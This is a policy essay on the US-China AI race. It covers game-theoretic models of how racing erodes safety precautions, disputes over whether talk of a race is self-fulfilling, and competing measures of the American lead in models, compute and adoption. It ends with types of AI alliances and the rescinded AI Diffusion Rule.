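*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) calculates how careful two teams would be if they really were racing for a single prize. Each team has a capability between 0 and some maximum µ, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the higher score builds the first AI. If that team chose a safety level of 0.7, the AI has a 70 percent chance of working and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

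A team receives a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 after any disaster. If the other team's AI works, it receives 1 minus its "enmity". An enmity of 0 means the team does not care who wins, and an enmity of 1 means it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have enmity 1 and capabilities of 1.4 and 1.0, and both know these values. If both choose total safety, they score 0.4 and 0, and the stronger team wins without risk. The weaker team gets nothing, so it has no reason to accept this. If it cuts its safety to 0.5, its score rises to 0.5 and it wins with a 50 percent chance of disaster. The stronger team must then cut its own safety to just below 0.9 to retake the lead. The cuts continue until the weaker team has no safety left and scores 1.0. To stay ahead, the stronger team can then keep a safety level of only about 0.4, so it wins with about a 60 percent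 chance of disaster.

With capabilities of 1.1 and 1.0, the same steps leave the winner with a safety level of 0.1 and a 90 percent chance of disaster. At enmity 1, a closer contest is more dangerous because the leader's safety level equals its lead.

Lower enmity makes the leader much safer, because its safety level is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of 0.4 and enmity of 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level of 0.8 and still win. The weaker team could overtake it only by dropping its own safety below 0.4, which would be worth less than 0.4 to that team. Letting the leader win is worth 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.4, so the weaker team has no reason to lower its safety to overtake.

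Armstrong and colleagues also found that knowledge can make a race more dangerous. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams with enmity 1, averaged over random capabilities:

| What each team knows | µ = 1 | µ = 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 33% |
| Both capabilities | 67% | 42% |

A higher µ means that skill counts for more and corner-cutting for less. The zero in the table arises because the teams don't know where they stand, so each expects to win half the time. At µ = 2, a team that cuts its safety from 1 to 0.9 raises its chance of winning by about 5 percentage points. It also adds a 10 percent risk of disaster in the half of cases it would have won anyway, which cancels the gain.

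A team that learns it is weak has little to lose by skipping precautions, since it would rarely win if it took them all. If both teams know each other's capability as well as their own, even two strong teams will cut corners when their capabilities are close. But when enmity and µ are both low, this full knowledge can be safer than each team knowing only its own capability.

Governments can still benefit from intelligence about each other, because the model assumes that both teams are racing. A government that learns its rival is not racing can slow down, as the United States could have done if it had counted the four Soviet missiles earlier. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) recommends tracking chip smuggling and the electricity use of Chinese data centers, because a false belief in a race could push the leaders of an American project into dangerous risks. It adds that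 Western observers have overestimated Chinese progress in the past.

The model partly supports the argument for American leadership. Aschenbrenner wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", meaning time to spend on safety, and in the model the leader always uses its lead that way. Rendall and colleagues doubt that the Trump administration would. An attempt to widen the lead can also backfire. If denying China chips increased the American lead from 0.2 to 0.3 but raised enmity from 0.5 to 1, the formula gives a fall in the leader's safety from 0.4 to 0.3. Nobody has measured the lead or the enmity between the United States and China, so the formula cannot show whether chip controls make AI development safer.

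Several assumptions in the model may not hold between states:

- One team wins and the race ends. If a rival can copy or match the winner within months, coming first is worth less and so is cutting corners to get there.
- Both teams want the same prize. China's published plans are mostly about something else.
- Each country is one team. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which also has two players, concedes that companies and smaller states take part. A government may have little control over how careful its companies are.
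- Every precaution costs speed. Armies and banks are reluctant to use systems they cannot rely on, so some safety work can help a developer to win. In the Atlantic Council responses, Esteban Ponce de León gives the example of Anthropic's "race to the top", in which a company adopts strict safety practices so that competitors have to match them.
- Both sides agree on what a disaster would cost. Ó hÉigeartaigh doubts that nuclear deterrence would have worked if decision-makers had held vastly different views of what the bombs could do, and in AI they do hold such views.
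- The teams settle their safety levels once and cannot make agreements. States negotiate over many years, and can inspect, threaten or sabotage each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a newer model, research creates a risk of disaster that all the firms share, and each learns of its rivals' internal progress only after a delay.

Such assumptions can decide the result in advance. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) describes the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each side does best by defecting although both would gain from cooperating. It measures a country's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's capability multiplied by a factor for the intensity of the rivalry. Safety work slows capability, and the formula leaves out the harm from a disaster, so both countries cut safety to the minimum. If the factor is 1, two countries that slow down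 equally are as secure as before. A country that pauses alone becomes less secure, which is the argument that opponents of slowing down usually make.

### Whether talk of a race creates one

The model treats enmity and the rival's aims as fixed. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in 2018 that the story of a race is dangerous even without a real race, because it can encourage developers to neglect safety and can make conflict more likely. Ó hÉigeartaigh went further in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), writing that the idea that China is racing to superintelligence and lasting dominance "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors" (quoted in Rendall and colleagues). He adds that a race needs at least two competitors who are trying to win.

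The fear is that talk of a race could be self-fulfilling. American companies and officials say that China is racing to build AGI, and Washington responds by removing rules at home and withholding chips. Beijing sees a rival openly seeking dominance, concludes that waiting is too risky, and begins the race to AGI that Americans had imagined.

Some evidence fits the early steps. In 2017 Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, warned American intelligence officials of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project", according to a New Yorker report that Liu cites. He said OpenAI would need billions of dollars from the government to keep up. One of the officials later concluded he was making a sales pitch. At a meeting in Shanghai in July 2025, a Chinese participant said the Action Plan's opening line, about a race for global dominance, made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety rules.

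The claim that the word "race" makes Beijing speed up has much less support. Paul Triolo of the Asia Society wrote in the DigiChina forum that the new Five-Year Plan is more concerned with security than the last one, which Beijing drafted before the broad American chip controls. China was therefore reacting to Washington's actions rather than to the word "race", and it responded by seeking independence in chips and other key technologies. The clause on AGI appeared eight months after the Action Plan, but Chinese laboratories had their own reasons to be interested in AGI, and the timing alone is weak evidence.

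The usual reply is that the rivalry would exist whatever Americans called it. In a 2017 plan, China's government set the goal of becoming a global AI leader by 2030, according to the United States Studies Centre's *Intelligent Everything*, and Liu traces American fears of losing an AI race to that plan. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh themselves accepted that the rhetoric reflected "real shifts in strategy", including China's. Alvin Graylin of the Asia Society, a critic of American policy, also calls the competition real in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, but he questions the belief that whoever reaches AGI first gains a permanent advantage.

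The reply refutes the claim that Americans invented the competition, but not Ó hÉigeartaigh's narrower claim, because a country can want to lead the world in AI without racing to build superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues observe that the United States has not consistently behaved like a country in a sprint either, since it has repeatedly loosened its controls on chips for China.

Both sides of this argument still describe a contest between two countries. He and Heeks (2025), in *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative*, object that this may misrepresent where AI capability lies. They want researchers to study other countries' own goals for AI, including those of poorer countries.

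## What unchallenged leadership means and how it is measured

American officials usually describe their goal as "leadership", and one country can lead the other even without agreement on what would count as winning. The term covers at least four aims, and a government can achieve one while failing at the rest.

A country is ahead when its best models or chips are better than its rival's, by a margin that can shrink. It sets the standards when other countries build on its technology, which then becomes their default even if a better product exists. It is dominant when no rival can realistically contest its position. Denial means keeping the rival from advancing at all, and it concerns the rival's capability rather than the gap between the two countries.

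The difference between staying ahead of China and denying it a capability matters most for dangerous capabilities. Suppose American models are eight months ahead of Chinese ones at breaking into computer networks. That lead satisfies an official who wants to be ahead, but an official who fears Chinese attacks gets only an eight-month delay before Chinese models match today's American ones. The delay helps if defenders use it to fix the weaknesses that the American models find.

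### From a few generations to "unchallenged"

American export policy once aimed at a relative lead, using a "sliding scale" to stay a couple of generations ahead of competitors in certain key technologies. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, abandoned that approach in a speech on 16 September 2022 (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). For technologies "such as advanced logic and memory chips", he said, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible". Three weeks later BIS imposed its broad chip controls on China.

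Sullivan was talking about chips and export controls, not AI models. His goal also went beyond a lead to denial. Sanctions had forced Russia to put dishwasher chips into military equipment, and he wanted export controls to "degrade" adversaries' battlefield abilities over time in the same way.

An official can check whether the country is two generations ahead. No lead ever counts as "as large as possible", because a larger one would always be better. Trump's goal of "unquestioned and unchallenged" leadership is even harder to meet, because a rival that keeps trying is a challenge however far behind it is. But the White House's aim for military AI in August 2026 was more modest, so the goal has not simply become more ambitious over time.

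Some proposals seek a lead in both the most advanced AI and the use of American technology abroad. *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan 2025), a report from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, proposes keeping the most advanced training in the United States and its closest allies. Other partners would get slightly less advanced computing power, so that they build on American technology rather than Chinese. The two aims can conflict, since a partner with enough chips could reach the frontier itself. Egan therefore wants safeguards to stop the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia from overtaking the United States in compute.

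### How many months behind

The government's own measure comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department unit that tests AI models. CAISI noted in an earlier evaluation of DeepSeek that the Action Plan directed it to evaluate Chinese frontier models and assess the adoption of foreign AI. In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, the most capable Chinese model it had evaluated by then, and put it about eight months behind the American frontier (CAISI, 2026).

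CAISI uses a method from school testing that treats each model as a student with ability θ and each task as an exam question with difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is σ(θ − δ), where σ is an S-shaped function that equals 50 percent when ability and difficulty match. CAISI fits these values to the results and converts ability into points, where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro got 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds were about 14 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek's model solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time. CAISI then drew trend lines through the scores of each country's best models and measured the time between the lines.

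The results behind the total vary widely by subject. On three sets of competition mathematics, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96 or 97 percent, within three points of GPT-5.5. On a partly private test of abstract reasoning it scored 46 percent to GPT-5.5's 79, and on a private test of rewriting software in another programming language it scored 44 to 78. DeepSeek's own tests put the model level with American models only two months old. CAISI's figure is more convincing because CAISI chose its tests in advance and included some that developers could not have trained on. But CAISI is not neutral, because its job includes advancing American leadership.

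The number of months also depends on how the tester defines the gap. The blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, notes that laboratories release models at intervals, so a Chinese model rarely has the same score as an American one. Suppose American models score 100 in January and 110 in June, and a Chinese model scores 105 in September. The Chinese model is eight months behind if the tester matches it to the January model, three if to the June model, and about five and a half if the tester draws a straight line between the two American scores.

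The size of a lead can depend on how it is measured. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by four months on average since January 2026, or eight points on its index. The frontier on that index has been rising by 14 points a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026). At that rate, an eight-point gain would take about seven months, not four.

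Other 2026 estimates of the American lead changed with each model release. In June David Sacks, who had left his White House post, put the lead at six to nine months, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). In July CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) matched that Chinese model to an American one six months older, or four months older in cyber skills alone. The Beijing startup Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 the same month, and the model placed third in the rankings of the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reports that Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute declared that China had caught up.

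Two months later Kimi K3 ranked ninth, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026). Government testers had already found it significantly worse than the latest frontier models at hacking tasks (UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities, 2026).

Two benchmarks showed very different gaps in autumn. In October an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at a record low of 3 percent, because DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on the LiveBench test against 83.4 for the best American model, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). In late November the best Chinese model scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's index and the best American one scored 65, a gap of 28 percent. Artificial Analysis had recently changed its tests, which accounts for some of the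 difference. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, which reports those scores, also cites an Epoch estimate of six to seven months between GLM 5.3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and suggests that the gap could reach nine months.

Epoch AI's index covers a longer period and gives a steadier measure. It shows that every frontier model since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Last spring's eight-month gap was therefore typical. These estimates also cover only models that companies have released, and they don't measure how many people use them.

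### Compute

The American lead is much larger in compute. The largest known AI data center, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, has computing capacity equivalent to 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) puts Huawei's center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which runs on Huawei's own chips, at about 81,000. That is about 5 percent of Colossus 2's capacity, although Epoch AI's *Our latest work* gives 7 percent. The ratio may fall further, since Epoch expects Horinger to reach 141,000 in early 2028, and Meta plans a site with 3.7 million by then.

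Comparing two sites cannot show how much compute each country has. Chinese companies have also rented chips in data centers elsewhere in Asia, so a count by location misses some of what they use. American export controls are one cause of China's compute shortage, which will not end soon. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei's chip output in 2028 would be about 11 percent of Nvidia's even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of the necessary memory.

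A large lead in compute has not produced an equally large lead in models. Egan cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given level of ability about every eight months. At that rate alone, a laboratory with a quarter of the leader's compute would need 16 months to match a model, and one with a twentieth would need almost three years. Chinese laboratories have taken about seven months. The calculation leaves out distillation and published research, which let a follower skip much of the leader's work, and the size of the largest data center is a poor guide to how much compute went into any one model. Egan expected the gap between models to widen if technical trends held and the controls had more effect. Tom's Hardware reports early signs of that in November 2026, after 16 months in which the gap had mostly not widened.

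People in Washington cite other inputs as signs that China is winning, and Zilan Qian examines several in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it cannot use the extra power for AI without advanced chips. Some well-known Chinese researchers have gone home, but 87 of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019 were still at American institutions in 2025.

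### Revenue, downloads and tokens

Measures of adoption ask who uses the models, and here the two countries trade places depending on the measure.

The United States leads in revenue. Z.ai, which in January 2026 became the first major Chinese AI developer to list on a stock exchange, had revenue of $105 million in 2025, according to CAISI. By Epoch AI's estimate, Anthropic's bill for computing power and infrastructure came to almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, which is about Z.ai's 2025 revenue every day. The comparison is a little unfair to Z.ai, whose revenue had been doubling every year. Chinese AI could remain unprofitable until 2030, partly because more than 1,100 models are competing in a price war, according to a Bloomberg Intelligence analyst. The price war also means that revenue understates the reach of Chinese models, because companies that charge very little can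 have many customers but small sales.

The analyst also finds that Chinese companies are closing the gap in user numbers. User counts overstate the success of free products such as DeepSeek's and Tencent's chatbots, because someone who opens one once a month may count the same as a company that runs its customer service on a paid model.

Open-weight models are China's strongest field. Counterpoint Research's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 shockwave* (2026) found no Western open model as capable as Kimi K3 or GLM-5.2 in July, and a Chinese model still led among open models in November. Downloads are a poor measure of use. CAISI downloaded the DeepSeek and Z.ai models from the sharing site Hugging Face to test them. Each of those downloads counts the same as one by a bank that then serves millions of customers from a single copy.

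The most quoted measure of use is traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace that gives developers access to many companies' models. OpenRouter counts traffic in tokens, the units in which models process text; a million tokens is about 750,000 English words. Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter* (2026) reports that the marketplace handled 210 trillion tokens in the week to 22 November 2026, and that the six Chinese models in its top nine accounted for 111 trillion, or 53 percent. *Yapay zekâ pazarında Çin rüzgarı sürüyor*, on the Turkish technology site DonanımHaber, reports that about a week later DeepSeek's newest model processed 100 trillion tokens in a week, more than the next nine models combined, and Chinese models had about two thirds of the traffic.

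The shares depend on what each report counts. For the week of 5–11 October, Dong-Ilbo's *Chinese AI firms challenge U.S. rivals on price* (2026) reports that Chinese models received about 48 percent of requests and that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic together received 40 percent. *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions*, in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, gives 87 trillion tokens for Chinese models and 19 trillion for American ones in the same week. These add up to 106 trillion of the 172 trillion tokens processed, so they probably cover only the highest-ranked models. Counting tokens also gives more weight to long tasks, such as a coding agent rereading thousands of lines at every step.

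American companies use Chinese models heavily too. Chinese models handled a record 58 percent of American companies' tokens on OpenRouter in July, according to Wallstreetcn's *接近六成，三倍于年初！美企对中国模型使用量激增*. AI Central's *Tug-of-War* puts the peak at 46 percent. Both describe a steep rise since January, which *Tug-of-War* links partly to the June suspension of access to two Anthropic models.

OpenRouter's customers are developers who want to compare models and switch easily, and they are unusually sensitive to price. Its figures exclude companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Google and people who use chatbots. OpenRouter also counts a token of routine text the same as a token of difficult research. DeepSeek charges 15 cents per million input tokens, and Anthropic charges $4 for Claude Opus 5.5. At those prices, DeepSeek's 100 trillion tokens would cost customers about $15 million, and the 6.55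 trillion that Opus processed in the same week would cost about $26 million. Actual bills differ because output costs more and repeated input costs less, but DeepSeek's model processed about 15 times as many tokens, possibly for less money.

### What eight months are worth to a buyer

A lead in capability need not become a lead in adoption because older abilities quickly become cheap. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. After *t* months, a job that costs *P* today therefore costs

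*P* × 13^(−*t*/12)

If the cost of doing a given job with AI falls 13-fold a year, it falls by a factor of about 5.5 in eight months (13^(8/12)). A job that costs $1 million on today's best model would therefore cost about $180,000 by the time a rival eight months behind could do it equally well.

The result depends on the rate, which varies between studies and tasks. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that the price of a given benchmark score falls five- to tenfold a year, and cites earlier work with rates from 3.2 to 24.5 on two mathematics tests.

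| Yearly fall in cost | Cost of a $1 million job after eight months |
| --- | --- |
| 3.2-fold | $460,000 |
| 5-fold | $340,000 |
| 10-fold | $220,000 |
| 13-fold | $180,000 |
| 24.5-fold | $120,000 |

A laboratory doing research or a team defending a network may be willing to pay full price now. A tax office that wants to sort letters can wait, and most of the world's office work is probably more like sorting letters. Once the Chinese model is available, the American lead no longer matters for that job, and the buyer chooses on price, convenience and trust.

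American companies can also compete on price. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a smaller American model of similar ability. DeepSeek's model was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its costs ranged from 53 percent lower to 41 percent higher. That advantage is much smaller than the gap between 15 cents and $4, which compares models of different quality. American companies have responded to Chinese prices with cheaper models, according to Dong-A Ilbo. Falling costs therefore do not guarantee that buyers will choose Chinese models.

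### The best model and the partners who run another

In 2028, the United States could have the best model in the world while most of its partners run cheaper Chinese models in their ministries, banks and schools. Whether it would have kept its lead depends on whether leadership is measured by model quality or by adoption.

By Sacks's test, whether "the world runs on the American technology stack", the United States has mostly lost. Several former officials worry about this outcome. Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch* reports that Emily Weinstein, a former Commerce Department official, told a CNAS panel that widespread use of Chinese AI in poorer countries could become a "Huawei model on steroids". Countries would depend on Chinese infrastructure that does not work with American systems. Saif Khan, a former adviser to the Commerce Secretary, expects much of the world to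 prefer Chinese open-weight models, at least on the margin.

The comparison with Huawei fits better when China supplies the data center, chips and maintenance, because the partner then depends on China much as it would with a Huawei phone network. But a partner can instead download an open-weight Chinese model and run it on Nvidia chips in an American company's cloud, and Beijing cannot take that copy back. More than 40 companies offer DeepSeek's newest model on OpenRouter, according to DonanımHaber. If partners relied on Chinese models in this way in 2028, the American stack would have lost the model layer but kept the chips, and China would have gained little money or control. China would still gain some influence, because developers who had written software around one Chinese model would find it easier to adopt the next, and the model might carry Beijing's political preferences.

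The American lead would matter more for military power, because the armed forces could use the best model for cyber defense or planning regardless of which model a partner's schools use. Ding's history of industrial revolutions suggests the lead would matter less for economic power, which it attributes to broad adoption rather than invention. On that view, the partners gain most because they get useful AI cheaply. An American government that cared mainly about its own growth should worry less about whose model Indonesia uses than about how many American factories and hospitals use any model at all.

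### How anyone would know that the race had been won

Qian asked people in Washington "How far ahead is far ahead?" and got no clear answer. Judging from their policies, the implicit answer was that a larger lead is always better. Sullivan has since written in *Foreign Affairs* that Washington "needs a clear definition of success" in its rivalry with China. Sacks came closest to defining success, but he did not specify what share of the world's AI would be enough, or for how long.

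Each kind of lead would need a different observation:

| Aim | What would show success | Position in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Being ahead | The best released models are American | True since 2023 on Epoch's index |
| A lead "as large as possible" | Nothing could | Not applicable |
| Setting the standards | Most developers abroad build on American models and chips | Chinese models lead on OpenRouter |
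| Dominance | No Chinese model comes near the top for years, and Chinese firms stop trying | Kimi K3 was third in July |
| Denial | Chinese models stop improving | They are still improving |

Officials and executives sometimes describe the lead by what it makes possible. In May 2026, Scott Bessent said the United States and China could set up a protocol on AI safety only because the United States was ahead, according to Axios' *The 3 big conflicts in AI race against China*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has written that democracies can slow AI development only by as much as their lead over China allows. This suggests a more practical test, that the lead is large enough if the country can take a given precaution, such as three more months of safety testing before a release, without falling behind.

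Amodei also wants the lead to be "as large as possible", which has the same problem as Sullivan's phrase. Qian argues that this is mostly anxiety, because people keep finding new areas in which China might be winning, so no measured gap reassures them. That explains some of the behavior, but figures support the worry about adoption. A usable target would need a size and a duration, for example six months ahead on CAISI's tests for two years. The United States may already have met a similar target, because the gap on Epoch's index has averaged seven months since 2023.

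## What kind of alliance is meant

If leadership means that the world runs on American technology, it depends on what other governments buy and what they stop their own companies from selling. The White House calls the arrangement it wants with these governments an alliance. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, described the Action Plan as groundwork for a global alliance "akin to NATO for cybersecurity and digital infrastructure".

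In a treaty alliance, states owe each other duties under an agreement they have ratified. People also use "alliance" for much looser arrangements. In a club, members share a benefit that they can refuse to outsiders, as the European Union's members do with their single market. In a coalition, governments work together on a task for as long as it suits them, like the states that drove Iraq out of Kuwait in 1991. A supplier and its customers owe each other only what their contract requires.

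The possible kinds of AI alliance differ in whether members have binding duties, whether benefits go both ways, whether members must avoid dealing with a rival, and whether they can leave on known terms.

| Arrangement | Binding duties | Benefits both ways | Exclusivity | Freedom to leave |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Treaty alliance | Yes, in a treaty | Each member helps the others | Limited to the treaty's subject | By formal notice |
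| Club | Conditions of membership | Members share the benefit | Outsiders get nothing | Yes, at the price of the benefit |
| Coalition | None in law | Only from the common task | Rare | At any time |
| Supplier and customers | Only the contract | Goods for money | Only if the contract says so | When the contract ends |

### NATO and the Action Plan

NATO's members have binding duties, though looser ones than many people think. The *North Atlantic Treaty* treats an armed attack on one member as an attack on all, and requires each to help with "such action as it deems necessary", which may or may not include force. The United States benefits from this commitment too, and NATO has invoked the clause only once, in support of the United States after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

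The North Atlantic Treaty is exclusive only in a narrow sense. Members promise not to make agreements that conflict with it, but Turkey took delivery of Russian air defense missiles in 2019 and remained a member. Since 1969, any member has been able to leave on one year's notice.

The White House wants an "enduring global alliance" too, but the full text of the Action Plan at AGORA describes two groups of countries on very different terms. The first group, "all countries willing to join", would be customers. They would get the American AI stack if their deals met American security requirements. The plan does not commit the United States to keep supplying them, and it does not forbid them to buy Chinese AI as well.

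The second group is "key allies", whom the State Department is to "induce" to adopt export controls that complement American ones. The White House wants the shared controls to cover existing American rules and "all future controls", so allies would be agreeing to rules not yet written. They would have some say because they are to work with Washington on new controls, but the plan provides no council or vote. Allies would also have to keep adversaries from supplying their own defense industries.

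The plan differs most from NATO in what happens when a country leaves. An ally that refused to follow the controls could face the foreign direct product rule or secondary tariffs, both of which can also apply to countries that never joined the alliance.

The foreign direct product rule lets BIS apply US export controls to certain foreign products made with American technology. Suppose a Japanese company uses such technology to build a chip-making machine in Japan and sells it to a Chinese factory. If BIS has written a rule covering that type of machine and that buyer, the company needs an American licence. If it ships without one, it risks fines and a place on the Entity List, which could cut it off from American parts. The threat works only while foreign companies need American technology, and each use of the rule gives them a reason to find alternatives.

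A secondary tariff is an import tax on a country's goods, imposed to punish that country for dealing with another. The White House does not define the term in the plan, but Trump used a similar tool in August 2025, when he put an extra 25 percent tariff on Indian goods because India was buying Russian oil. If the US used one against backfill, it could tax Dutch medicines because a Dutch company had sold machines to a Chinese chip factory. American buyers and exporters who have nothing to do with chips would share the cost.

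### Earlier plans for a technology alliance

The idea of organizing allies around AI is older than the Action Plan. In 2020 researchers at CSET proposed ten joint initiatives, each with its own list of best partners, which makes their plan a set of coalitions in the terms above. They chose Taiwan, South Korea, Japan, Israel, Singapore and the Netherlands for export controls that exploit "hardware chokepoints", and a different group, which included India, for privacy research.

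CSET also surveyed officials from more than a dozen allied and partner countries, and 80 percent said their country considered the United States a reliable partner on AI. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because the survey came before the disputes over chips and tariffs, and officials may hesitate to tell an American institute that the United States is unreliable.

In September 2020, the Pentagon set up the AI Partnership for Defense, which began with 13 countries. Their defense officials met to compare practices on ethics, data and the use of AI by armed forces that fight together. The partnership imposed no export controls. Jared Cohen and Richard Fontaine proposed a group of 12 "techno-democracies" in *Foreign Affairs* the same year, which would coordinate policy on a wider range of technologies.

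Dario Amodei's proposal of October 2024, which he called an "entente", was closer to a club. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, a commentary in the *Journal of Political Risk*, describes a coalition of democracies that would secure its supply chain, build AI quickly, and keep chips and chip-making machines from authoritarian states. The coalition would use AI to gain military superiority ("the stick") and offer the benefits of AI ("the carrot") to more and more countries that supported its strategy of promoting democracy. Two months later, *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) also called for working with allies to secure a "democratic advantage" at the frontier. Eric Schmidt, who had chaired the National Security Commission on AI, was a co-author.

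The Action Plan doesn't require buyers to be democracies, so an autocracy can buy on the same terms as anyone else. The physicist Max Tegmark made a more basic objection to the entente, that if nobody knows how to control the systems the coalition is racing to build, it could beat its rivals and still lose control of its own AI.

### The Diffusion Rule as an alliance by licence

In January 2025 Biden's officials turned the idea of a club into a regulation. Their model was a deal with G42, a technology company in the United Arab Emirates, which Winter-Levy (2025), in *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread*, describes. G42 gave up its stakes in Chinese companies, removed its Huawei equipment and took Microsoft as a partner, and in return it got access to Nvidia chips. The negotiations took months. Officials wanted standard terms that they could offer to everyone,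 so the AI Diffusion Rule sorted countries into three tiers:

| Tier | Countries | Advanced AI chips they could buy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Top | 18 partners, among them Britain, Germany, Japan and Taiwan | As many as they liked |
| Middle | Most of the world, including Poland, India, Israel and the UAE | About 50,000 per country through 2027, or 100,000 if the government signed an agreement with Washington |
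| Bottom | China and other adversaries | Effectively none, as before |

The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes ways to exceed the middle tier's cap on chips. Orders of up to about 1,700 chips needed no licence and did not count toward the cap. A local company that met American security standards could buy up to 320,000 over two years. A government could double its cap by aligning its export controls, technology security and clean energy efforts with those of the United States.

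The big American cloud companies could also build abroad, but they had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States and no more than 7 percent in any one middle-tier country. For comparison, 50,000 of the H100 chips in use at the time would supply about 3 percent of the Colossus 2 data center's capacity.

The tiers did not follow existing alliances. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 740* (2025) lists the 18 in the favored tier, including Ireland, which is militarily neutral, and Taiwan, which has no defense treaty with the United States. The middle tier included 19 of NATO's 32 members, as well as Israel and Singapore, two of the six countries that CSET had picked as the best partners on chokepoints.

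Poland's reaction shows that allies were bothered most by being placed in a lower tier. Dariusz Standerski, a deputy digital affairs minister, said that the country was using less than 10 percent of its allowance and expected a problem only in the long term (Notes from Poland, *Concern as Poland including on US list of countries with restricted AI*, 2025). But President Andrzej Duda complained that Poland was in the "second basket" of countries, outside those Washington trusted most (Small Wars Journal, 2025). The computer scientist Piotr Sankowski concluded that middle-tier countries "should forget about developing their own superintelligence".

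Estonia's government called the restrictions on allies "thoughtless and harmful", according to AFP's *Estonia slams 'harmful' US curbs on AI chip exports* (2025). Ten EU countries were in the top tier and 17 were not, which members of the European Parliament saw as a challenge to the single market, according to the parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025).

Nvidia and Oracle had an obvious self-interest in lobbying hard against the rule, but they also argued that countries facing caps would turn to Chinese suppliers. Biden's officials answered that China could not yet export many AI chips, and Winter-Levy found no sign that Huawei had equipped a data center abroad with its own advanced chips. Amodei supported the rule, as did Matt Pottinger, Trump's former deputy national security adviser.

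Nobody ever had to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, because the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) told its enforcement officials to ignore it on 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance deadline. *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gives as one reason that the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". BIS also promised to issue a replacement later.

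The rule setting the caps was rescinded, so it is unknown whether allies would have accepted such terms or looked elsewhere. CNAS (2025) concluded that other countries had still learned from the rule that Washington was willing and able to control their access to compute.

### The case for acting with allies

The argument behind all these plans has three premises:

1. Companies in allied countries control steps in making AI chips that China cannot easily replace.
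2. If the United States restricts one of those steps alone, allied companies can backfill.
3. Allies that join in gain more than they lose.

If all three hold, Washington should seek joint controls and can expect allies to agree to them.

The evidence for the first premise is strong. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) identifies ASML, TSMC and Nvidia as chokepoints, and only Nvidia is American. Other allied companies control less well-known chokepoints.

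| Company | Country | Step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nvidia | United States | Designs the leading AI chips |
| TSMC | Taiwan | Manufactures most of the advanced chips that others design |
| ASML | Netherlands | Sells the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits |
| Zeiss | Germany | Makes the mirrors inside ASML's machines |
| SK Hynix and Samsung | South Korea | Make most of the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to AI chips |
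| Tokyo Electron | Japan | Makes most of the machines that coat wafers with light-sensitive material and develop them |

The United States also depends on these companies. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma*, Sebastian Mallaby calls complete independence a "crazy objective" because even America does not have it.

The second premise is sound for chip-making machines, where European and Japanese companies compete with American ones. It matters less where an American company has no close rival. Nvidia, for example, had no close rival in advanced AI chips when the Biden administration wrote the Diffusion Rule.

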